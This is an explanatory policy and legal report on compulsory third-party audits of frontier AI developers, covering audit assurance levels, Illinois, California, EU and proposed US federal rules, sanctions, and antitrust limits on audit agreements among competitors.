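# Mandatory third-party audits of frontier AI developers: competition-law limits and routes to enforcement

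## What an audit requirement is and who can impose it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most of what outsiders know about the safety of these models comes from the developers themselves. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines non-public information to check whether a developer's safety claims are true and its practices sound. Developers have mostly agreed to such audits voluntarily, on terms they negotiated, but an audit requirement makes them compulsory. The requirement may come from a statute, an agreement among developers, or a private company whose services a developer cannot do without. When private firms impose it, the requirement can also keep a competitor out of the market. Competition law (antitrust law, in American usage) limits what firms may do to their competitors and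 customers, whatever their reasons.

### Audit, evaluation and certification

People use the words "auditor" and "evaluator" loosely. In the White House Accord of September 2026, six AI companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A binding rule would have to specify which, because the two jobs differ in cost and in what they can prove.

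*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers a careful vocabulary for third-party audits. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, founded an institute that campaigns for them (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Several co-authors work at organizations that already test frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research. The paper is therefore partly a proposal by people who might supply the audits, which matters more for its recommendations than for its definitions.

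An evaluation here is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might give a model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it solves. Verification confirms that a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a developer says it used in training. In an audit, an outside body with deep access to non-public information does both. It verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against a stated standard. After the hacking test, an auditor would also check whether customers are using the version that was tested and whether managers followed the company's own release policy.

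The wider scope matters because a correct finding about one model can give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an audit that finds the flagship product well controlled but doesn't examine a riskier internal model. Evaluations are also limited even for the models they cover. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to infer much from test results about behavior outside the test settings.

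Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a developer or model meets a standard. An audit report can run to many pages of scope, assumptions and reservations. A certificate reduces these to a yes or no, which a supplier can easily write into a contract. The UL safety mark, which manufacturers of consumer products apply after certification, appears on 22 billion products a year. The European CE mark looks similar but often rests on the manufacturer's own declaration, although an accredited outside body assesses high-risk products.

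The value of a certificate depends on the independence of whoever grants it. Brundage and colleagues recount how the US aviation regulator delegated so much of its work that Boeing self-certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, the aircraft whose two crashes killed 346 people. AI adds another difficulty because a developer can change a model the week after receiving a certificate. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose certificates that lapse automatically when the system changes materially.

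### Four levels of assurance

How much an audit proves depends on what the auditor gets to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

At AAL-1 the auditor studies a single system. It has black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside the model. It can try several versions of the model and switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The company gives the auditor an organization chart, written statements and a limited set of documents, and the auditor interviews key staff. It then runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and the paper concedes that standards in some other fields would not count this as an audit.

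An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It has gray-box access, which gives a partial view of the model's inner workings, and it can read training logs, incident records and the company's safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe). It repeats a sample of the developer's tests to check the published results, and confirms that the model it is testing is the one in use. It also compares written procedures with what staff say happens in practice. This work can expose carelessness or selective reporting of favorable results.

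At AAL-3, the auditor may examine any process or decision in the company and follows large training runs and releases as they happen. It also has white-box access, a full view of the model including its weights, the numerical values that training produces. Someone other than the developer has to pay for the audit. AAL-4 assumes that the company is actively trying to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, check cryptographic records of what the hardware has been doing, and may destroy sample chips to look for tampering. In the paper, this level is meant for arms control, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

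| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | What can still escape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Compromised monitoring tools, collusion among several parties |
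| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper describes the costs as very uncertain, and the later dates assume that large investments begin soon. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Outside assessors' access has since expanded, but unevenly. Late in 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the project, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of unfinished models. In January, Brundage and colleagues had written that outside evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or model internals. Parts of the new access go well beyond AAL-1, but each of the four has a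 defined topic, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and nobody is auditing the company as a whole.

A rule that requires only "an independent audit" might be satisfied by three weeks of testing through an interface, or it might demand several years of access to everything. Whoever sets the length and level of access decides how burdensome the requirement is, and possibly which developers can meet it.

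### What can be withheld, and by whom

An audit duty is a legal obligation to undergo an audit, backed by penalties, that does not itself block the release of a model. Illinois has enacted an annual duty of this kind. If a developer ignores such a duty, its model can stay on sale while the authorities prepare a case. An access condition withholds something the developer needs until the developer passes an audit. Delay then hurts the developer, and nobody has to go to court to enforce the condition. A condition imposed by mistake or out of self-interest is therefore more dangerous than a mistaken duty, because the developer may run out of money before anyone reviews the decision.

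The most direct way to impose an audit requirement is to withhold permission to release a system that hasn't met it. The EU's AI Act will do this for certain "high-risk" uses, such as deciding on loans, by requiring a conformity assessment before a system reaches the market. Fortune describes that assessment as external, although the Act lets providers of most such systems carry it out themselves. A cloud company can withhold the computing power a developer needs to train a model and run it for customers, an insurer can refuse cover, and a customer can refuse to buy. Refusing to buy has little force against a developer that sells nothing yet; Brundage and colleagues name Safe Superintelligence as a company that does not prioritize external deployment. Several parties can require the same certificate. For example, manufacturers need CE compliance to enter the EU market, and retailers and insurers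 ask for it too.

Only a legislature can bind every developer in its territory, and it can impose an audit either as a duty or as a condition. Rival developers can agree on an audit standard for themselves, and might then refuse to deal with any developer that rejects it. A gatekeeper, meaning a private firm whose refusal to deal can keep a developer from building or selling a model, can require an audit in its own terms, alone or together with other gatekeepers. Businesses have organized inspections collectively before. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. A public buyer, such as a defense ministry, can also refuse to purchase unaudited models. Brundage and colleagues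 favor that route as a middle course between doing nothing and regulating the whole industry.

### The basics of competition law

In the United States, the first question is whether firms acted together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so it doesn't reach a firm that decides alone. Section 2 covers monopolization, which a single firm can commit, but the plaintiff must show that the firm has monopoly power and gained or kept it by means other than a better product or good fortune. The distinction between acting alone and acting together is not always clear. A cloud provider acts alone if it flatly refuses to serve a developer, but it has made an agreement if the developer signs a contract with an audit clause.

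Courts read Section 1 as forbidding only unreasonable restraints, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018) sets out two tests for identifying them. Under the per se rule, courts condemn a small group of agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their actual effects, because agreements of that type nearly always reduce competition and output. Typically only horizontal agreements, those between competitors, fall under this rule. Courts judge nearly all vertical agreements, those between firms at different levels of a supply chain, under the second test, the rule of reason.

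The rule of reason proceeds in three steps, and the burden of proof moves between the parties:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint substantially harms competition, to the detriment of consumers in a defined market. Direct proof would be higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Indirect proof combines market power, the ability to raise prices profitably by restricting output, with some evidence that the restraint harms competition.
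2. The defendant must then show a reason for the restraint that favors competition. A firm that insists on audits might argue that buyers can compare models better, and buy more of them, when they can trust the safety claims.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same benefit, such as a choice among several qualified auditors.

Many cases fail at the first step. American Express had barred merchants from steering customers toward other credit cards, and the federal government and several states showed that its merchant fees had risen, but they lost 5–4. The majority held that the market included cardholders as well as merchants, so higher merchant fees proved little, and it noted that card transaction volume had grown by 30% between 2008 and 2013. A developer that complains about an audit requirement faces the same difficulty,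 because its own lost revenue does not show that buyers of AI services are worse off.

Agreements between competitors are easier to challenge than vertical restraints, even when the per se rule does not apply. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that it had not needed a precise market definition in an earlier case about dentists who jointly refused to give X-rays to insurers. It requires one for vertical restraints because they often pose no risk to competition unless the company imposing them has market power.

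EU law makes a similar first distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and coordinated conduct between firms, and Article 102 covers abuse by a firm in a dominant position. Under Article 101, an agreement can restrict competition "by object" or "by effect". A restriction by object is harmful enough by nature, read in its legal and economic context, that the authority need not prove effects. For a restriction by effect, the authority must compare the market with how it would have looked without the agreement. These categories resemble the per se rule and the rule of reason, but unlike under the per se rule, firms can in principle defend even a restriction by object by proving that it brings benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable, and that real competition survives.

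### Who can sue

American antitrust law relies heavily on private plaintiffs. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, anyone injured in their business or property by an antitrust violation may sue in federal court and recover three times their damages (treble damages), plus a reasonable attorney's fee. The plaintiff has four years to sue, and courts require that the loss result from the harm to competition rather than just from the defendant's conduct. The plaintiff can also seek an injunction, which a developer without computing power may want more urgently than money. The treatise chapter *Private Antitrust Suits* points out that if the developer has gone bankrupt and has a trustee, only the trustee can pursue the claim.

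Public authorities can act as well. The Department of Justice brings civil and criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces its own statute. The federal government can recover treble damages for its own losses, and a state attorney general can sue on behalf of the state's residents. In the EU, enforcement rests more with the European Commission and national authorities, which can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Injured firms can claim compensation in national courts, but only for what they lost.

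### Developer D

These rules are easier to compare using a hypothetical company, Developer D, which has $2 billion in annual revenue and has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. D is subject to the heavier duties in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which apply to developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. D refuses an audit that it believes larger rivals designed to favor themselves.

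Cost alone would be a weak reason to refuse. At the estimates above, an AAL-1 audit would take at most 0.03% of D's revenue, and a $1 million AAL-2 audit 0.05%. D has a better argument if the standard copies the internal procedures of a larger rival, so that the rival passes at once while D must spend a year rebuilding its systems. There is also a less flattering explanation. Brundage and colleagues warn that without audits a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower expense, and D may simply want to keep that advantage. The hypothetical leaves open which account is true. It has four variants:

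- A law penalizes D. The legislature has imposed an audit duty, and the state seeks a penalty for D's refusal. No private firm has agreed to anything, so D would attack the law itself, on constitutional grounds or as being in conflict with federal law.
- Rivals shut D out. The larger developers agree to deal only with companies that pass the audit. D would call this a group boycott, an agreement among firms to refuse to deal with another firm or to deal only on set terms, and would press for the per se rule.
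- A cloud provider refuses compute. It will not serve D without a certificate. If it decided alone, D must rely on Section 2 or Article 102 and show that the provider has the necessary power. D's suspicion will be stronger if the provider also trains models of its own, as Google does.
- Insurers refuse cover. Several of them turn D away for lack of the same certificate. They may each have reached that decision separately, because the risk looked bad, or they may have agreed on it. Section 1 reaches only the agreement, and from D's side the two can look exactly alike.

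## Laws that require audits of frontier developers

Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it in July. Much of its text is modeled on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but those laws rely on developers to assess their own risks and publish the results, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. The European Union relies on a regulator that can order an evaluation. Several proposals are before Congress, but it has passed none.

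### Which developers Illinois covers, and from when

The audit duty falls on a "large frontier developer". The thresholds match those in California's SB 53 (10^26 computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue), and a company counts even if it has only started such a training run. The Illinois General Assembly included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the operations count, so a developer cannot stay under the limit by splitting its training into stages. It also included affiliates' revenue, so a developer cannot avoid the duty by moving the model into a small subsidiary. Developer D is above both thresholds, so the duty applies to it. The duty would not cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales and no high-revenue affiliate, however capable its model.

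The Act deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. An Illinois auditor therefore has no reason to check whether a model discriminates against job applicants or gives bad medical advice.

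Law firms have summarized the start dates differently. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives this rule correctly. The duty to write and publish a safety framework also begins in 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* also puts transparency reporting in 2028, but the statute gives no such date for the report that a developer must publish with each new model. The confusion may arise because a large developer's report must summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, and Illinois does not require a framework until 2028.

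Sources differ even on the signing date. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives July 6, and Latham & Watkins (2026) give July 7. The difference doesn't matter, because the Act fixes its own dates. The lack of a deadline for finishing the audit could matter more. From 2028 a developer must "annually retain" an auditor, so D could argue that it complies by hiring one in December 2028, and the first report might then not appear until well into 2029.

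### What the Illinois auditor checks

D would choose its own auditor. Illinois does not license these auditors or keep a list of approved firms. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither D nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. D may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the findings.

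These rules exclude an auditor that owns shares in D, but they are less clear about one that earns most of its income from D and hopes to be rehired. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest", and it set no waiting period for people who move between D and its auditor. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial auditing, where professional bodies have written the standards down. Frontier AI has no equivalent that the whole field accepts, so in the early years D and its auditor will have considerable freedom to decide what a proper audit looks like.

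The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the Act requires D to publish. D can impose security rules, such as requiring auditors to read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking and copying. The Act refers to materials but does not mention access to the model itself. An auditor might therefore finish the audit without testing the model, although even AAL-1, the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose, includes tests for dangerous capabilities.

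The most important limit is that D sets part of the standard it is audited against. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires D to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how D approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its cybersecurity, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. But D decides what the thresholds are. If its framework promises one week of testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and D does that testing, the auditor can report that D complied even if biologists consider a week far too little.

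A second provision in the same section gives the audit more substance by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Because the audit covers the whole section, an auditor can plausibly claim the right to ask whether D's public safety claims are true, which is hard to establish from policy documents alone. The auditor must also assess D's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. How much an Illinois audit reveals will depend on how thoroughly auditors examine these claims and controls.

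The auditor must report whether D substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements where they apply. The report also lists the method, the kinds of information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, D must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. D must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency.

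D may redact the report where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state's ordinary right to see the report is subject to the same redactions. D must keep the full version while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

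### What Illinois can do about a refusal

Under the Illinois Act, a large developer that fails to get the required audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so a customer or competitor cannot use it to sue a developer for skipping an audit.

A bad audit report does not itself trigger a penalty, but it can lead to one. Failing to follow one's own framework is a separate violation with the same maximum penalty, and a published list of deviations gives a prosecutor a good starting point. Refusing an audit avoids this risk, as well as the duty to publish, which begins only when the developer receives a report. A developer with serious failings might therefore sensibly prefer to pay the penalty for having no audit.

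The Illinois Act does not make the audit a condition of release. A developer can launch a new model without an audit, or after one that went badly. The closest requirement is that, from the start of 2027, a large developer must pay a fee and keep a current disclosure statement on file with the state to build or run a frontier model in Illinois. The statement must list names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and the state agency can ask for more information, but the Act does not require a completed audit for filing. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day. Under the definitions set out earlier, Illinois has created an audit duty and a separate registration requirement.

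### California regulates the auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a state designation for expert auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a register of auditors. Neither bill requires developers to hire an auditor.

SB 813 calls the designated experts independent verification organizations, or IVOs. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must work out how auditors can apply for and lose the designation, and what criteria they must meet. The criteria have to cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under assessment. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, also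 calls the framework voluntary.

The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. Antitrust immunity rules determine whether the state's invitation protects any agreements those engineers reach.

Earlier versions of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered developers much more. A state-designated private body would have certified models. If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This is a safe harbor, a rule that reduces or removes liability for conduct that meets stated conditions.

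An analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee criticized the arrangement as an immunity shield and noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed this version, although business and consumer lawyers are often on opposite sides in liability disputes.

The final law omits the presumption. An audit performed to one of the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. D could show a jury that it had been audited, and the jury could still find D careless. Failure to meet one of the standards does not by itself create liability. Verification therefore gives D some useful evidence for a future trial, which is a fairly weak reason to pay for it now.

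The stricter rules in AB 1405 apply to auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of D's compliance with SB 53 would probably count, even though SB 53 does not require one. An auditor that worked only on the Illinois requirement probably would not need to register, since auditors must state on the registration form which California laws they work under.

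Registration itself looks easy. An applicant describes its services in up to 500 words, lists its certifications, explains its procedures and pays a fee that cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the system. The rules of conduct are more demanding than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not assess systems or controls that it materially helped to design or operate.
- It may not assign a person who held a relevant job at the audited company during the previous 12 months.
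- A person working on an audit may not negotiate for a job with the company while it lasts.
- The report must disclose gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards, which should make it easier for accounting firms to enter the market. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after notice and a chance to correct the problem, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. California regulates auditors more fully than Illinois, whose rules are thin, but of the two states only Illinois requires audits.

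### The European Union can order an evaluation

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. D's model is well above that level, so the presumption applies if D offers it in Europe. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, but does not say that an outsider must do the evaluation.

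The European Commission published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits them to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing, but allows two exceptions.

A signatory can skip the external evaluation of a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already been adequately assessed. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early for suitable evaluators (the Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days) and could not appoint any. The signatory must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

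There are good reasons for both exceptions. Repeating a full evaluation for every minor update would waste the time of a small number of experts, and a developer should not have to stop work because those experts are busy. But in each case the developer first decides whether the exception applies, although it has an interest in the answer, and the Commission has to detect a bad decision afterward.

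A developer can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025. It must then show the Commission that it meets the Act's requirements by other adequate means. If D refused to sign and refused outside evaluators, that alone would not break the law, but it would invite closer questions from the Commission.

Developers have much less choice about the Commission's own powers. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself when the information it has obtained is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. This is close to a compulsory audit by an outsider the developer did not choose, though it covers a model and the duties attached to it, and it happens when the Commission decides rather than every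 year.

The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 lets it fine a developer for breaching the Act's duties, refusing to give evaluators access, or failing to carry out a measure it has requested. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard before the Commission imposes a fine and can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

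Under the European rule, D can release its model without showing anyone a certificate, so the rule is not an access condition in the usual sense. But the Commission can later take away D's market access, and D cannot refuse the Commission's experts just by paying a small fixed penalty.

### Proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has the most fully developed audit system of any federal bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action as of September 9.

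Unlike Illinois, the bill separates checking whether a developer follows its framework from judging the framework itself. Each large developer would hire an auditor to certify that it follows its own published framework, according to a Foundation for American Innovation article supporting the bill. For "very large" developers, licensed verification organizations would also judge whether the framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. In the earlier example of the single week of biological testing, the auditor would confirm that D did the testing, and the verification organization could say that a week was not enough. D's revenue alone does not determine whether it would face this second check, because the bill also considers development spending.

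The Foundation for American Innovation likes this design because Congress would not have to write technical standards that soon go out of date. The licensed organizations could revise their methods as models change. But private bodies that decide what counts as adequate hold real power over developers, and the companies with the most to gain from a particular standard will try to influence it. The California committee saw the same weakness in Fathom's bill. If D's rivals shaped the verifiers' methods, D would have a stronger complaint under this bill than under Illinois law, which lets D write its own framework.

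The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. This power would not hold back every model until it had been audited, and a missed audit alone would not obviously count as an imminent risk.

As introduced, the bill would override state laws that impose new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would leave states their powers over matters such as consumer protection and children's safety. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors argue for one national rule in place of a patchwork of state laws. The Illinois audit duty would be an obvious candidate for override. If it is not overridden,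 the Illinois Act allows a developer to comply by following a federal rule that the state agency has designated, but only if that rule requires independent audits at least equivalent to those the Act requires.

Trahan has since been reworking the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), dated December 1, relays a Politico report that her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also widen the duty to report safety incidents and require new disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build new models largely without people. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Under the earlier version, a federal audit would probably replace the Illinois one for D. Under the reworked version, D might face both, depending on whether a court considered the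 Illinois rule stricter.

Lau and colleagues report that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a separate proposal in November. The American AI Security Act would go further by requiring government review before release. This would be an access condition for the developers the act covers, but the government would conduct the review instead of an independent auditor.

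Anthropic has drafted a bill, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles on November 30. Neither is binding unless Congress enacts it. A developer may well know more than a legislator about what a useful audit requires, but it is also likely to consider its own current practices reasonable, so a smaller competitor such as D has reason to read Anthropic's draft carefully.

No federal audit requirement was in force on December 1, 2026. Pending bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, which probably helps Trahan's version more than the original. Her bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

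### Which sanction would change D's decision

Comparing each sanction with D's annual revenue of $2 billion gives a rough idea of its severity. The amounts below are legal maximums, and a court or regulator could impose much less.

| Sanction | Maximum for D | Share of annual revenue | Can it take the model off the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first missed audit | $1 million | 0.05% | No |
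| Illinois, each later missed audit | $3 million | 0.15% | No |
| Illinois, a full year without a disclosure statement | $365,000 | 0.02% | Operating becomes unlawful, but the stated sanction is a daily fine |
| EU, breach of duties or refusal of access | $60 million | 3% | Yes, if the Commission requests withdrawal |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order (not law) | No fixed amount | Depends on how long it lasts | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk |

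Illinois's penalties would be high enough to make D accept audits if the auditor's fee were its only concern. If D refused for five years and the attorney general won the maximum penalty each time, D would pay $13 million, compared with about $5 million for five audits at the lower estimate for AAL-2. Refusing would be cheaper only if D expected to pay less than about 38% of the maximum on average. That is possible, since the attorney general has to bring a civil action and the penalty depends on severity, but taking that risk to save $1 million a year would make little sense.

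The result changes if D has more at stake than the fee. D's best argument in the hypothetical was that rivals had designed the audit around their own procedures. That argument is weak in Illinois, because D picks the auditor and writes the framework that the auditor measures D against. The framework must describe how D incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and larger companies may dominate that consensus, but D has considerable freedom in how it responds. A careful developer that merely distrusts its rivals should be able to accept an Illinois audit.

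A careless developer has a better reason to refuse an audit. If the audit would reveal that D ignored its own safety rules, D might lose customers worth far more than $3 million, and the attorney general would get evidence. The Illinois penalty is therefore weakest against the company that most needs an audit. Tying the penalty to revenue would partly correct this, as would letting the state appoint an auditor when a developer fails to hire one.

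The EU maximum is 20 times the highest Illinois penalty. If complying would cost D $20 million in new procedures and lost time, no single Illinois penalty would come near that amount. A $60 million EU fine would make compliance worthwhile if D thought the chance of being fined that much was more than one in three. D may reasonably think the chance is lower, because the Commission would have to build a case and could choose a smaller fine.

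Losing the European market would matter more to D than the fine. If European customers supplied a fifth of D's revenue, or $400 million a year, its lost sales would exceed the maximum fine after about 55 days out of the market. D would probably let the Commission's experts in well before then, even if it thought their evaluation was misguided.

Review before release would work even faster. If D's next model were to bring in a quarter of its revenue, each month of delay would cost D about $42 million, or about 14 times the top Illinois penalty. D would start losing money before anyone had proved that it did something wrong, and a slow review would cost it the same amount however careful it had been.

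## Audit requirements agreed among competing developers

Competing developers could make audits compulsory for one another as soon as they signed an agreement, without waiting for Congress. The agreement could cost a developer far more than an Illinois penalty if the others control something it needs. It would fall under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Its legality would depend mostly on what the developers promise to do about the audit result, and much less on how strict the audit is.

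### What the developers might promise

The least restrictive agreement is for each company to hire its own outside auditor. It barely reduces competition, because each company stays free to choose its prices, products and release dates. Section 1 doesn't apply if a company makes this commitment alone, as Anthropic did on September 12, 2026. In an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed the company to giving independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that this step requires no coordination between competitors.

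Even an agreement to be audited can be harmful if it limits how deep the audits go. Developers that agree to undergo an AAL-1 audit and nothing deeper have agreed not to compete on safety. In a similar case in 1969, the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled.

Developers could go further and adopt a common audit standard. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists shared standards among the useful forms of cooperation because they raise the safety baseline and make developers easier to compare. A buyer can't easily compare two audit reports if the auditors asked different questions. But, as D suspects, a developer that helps write the questions will be tempted to choose ones it already answers well.

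A promise to pause when an auditor reports a failure is riskier under competition law. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme in which a developer tells its competitors when a model fails a safety threshold, and all of them stop developing that type of model until adequate safeguards exist. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but warns that a court could readily see it as an agreement to restrict output, because customers would get new models later than if the developers had kept competing.

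The riskiest promise is to refuse to do business with any developer that has not passed an audit, because it puts pressure on companies that never agreed to it. The other promises bind only the companies that made them.

### How courts have treated private rules and safety seals

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the private policing of a whole trade in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941). Dress manufacturers, angry that cheaper producers copied their designs, formed a guild whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, audited its members' books, fined members who broke the rules and ran its own trial and appeal tribunals. Its members made more than 60% of the dresses in the higher price range, and over 12,000 retailers signed up, many because they feared losing supplies.

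The Court held that the Federal Trade Commission had been right to exclude the guild's evidence that its boycott was a reasonable response to an unfair practice. It added that even if copying were unlawful, competitors could not combine to punish it themselves. Developers who believe that D is reckless would have to address that reasoning.

*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961) is closer to an AI audit because it involved a safety seal. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and appliance makers, tested gas appliances and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners twice submitted a ceramic burner for heating buildings and twice failed to get the seal. It claimed that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved models, that the tests were not objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that the utilities refused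 to supply gas for burners without the seal.

The lower courts dismissed the case because the loss of one manufacturer had not harmed the public. The Supreme Court reversed, and treated the joint refusal to supply gas as a per se violation. It was ruling on the complaint alone, so it assumed that everything Radiant Burners alleged was true. The case therefore doesn't show that the Court would have ruled the same way if the test had been fair. The seal was so powerful because a burner without it would get no gas and so be useless. If gas had been available, a burner without the seal might still have found buyers.

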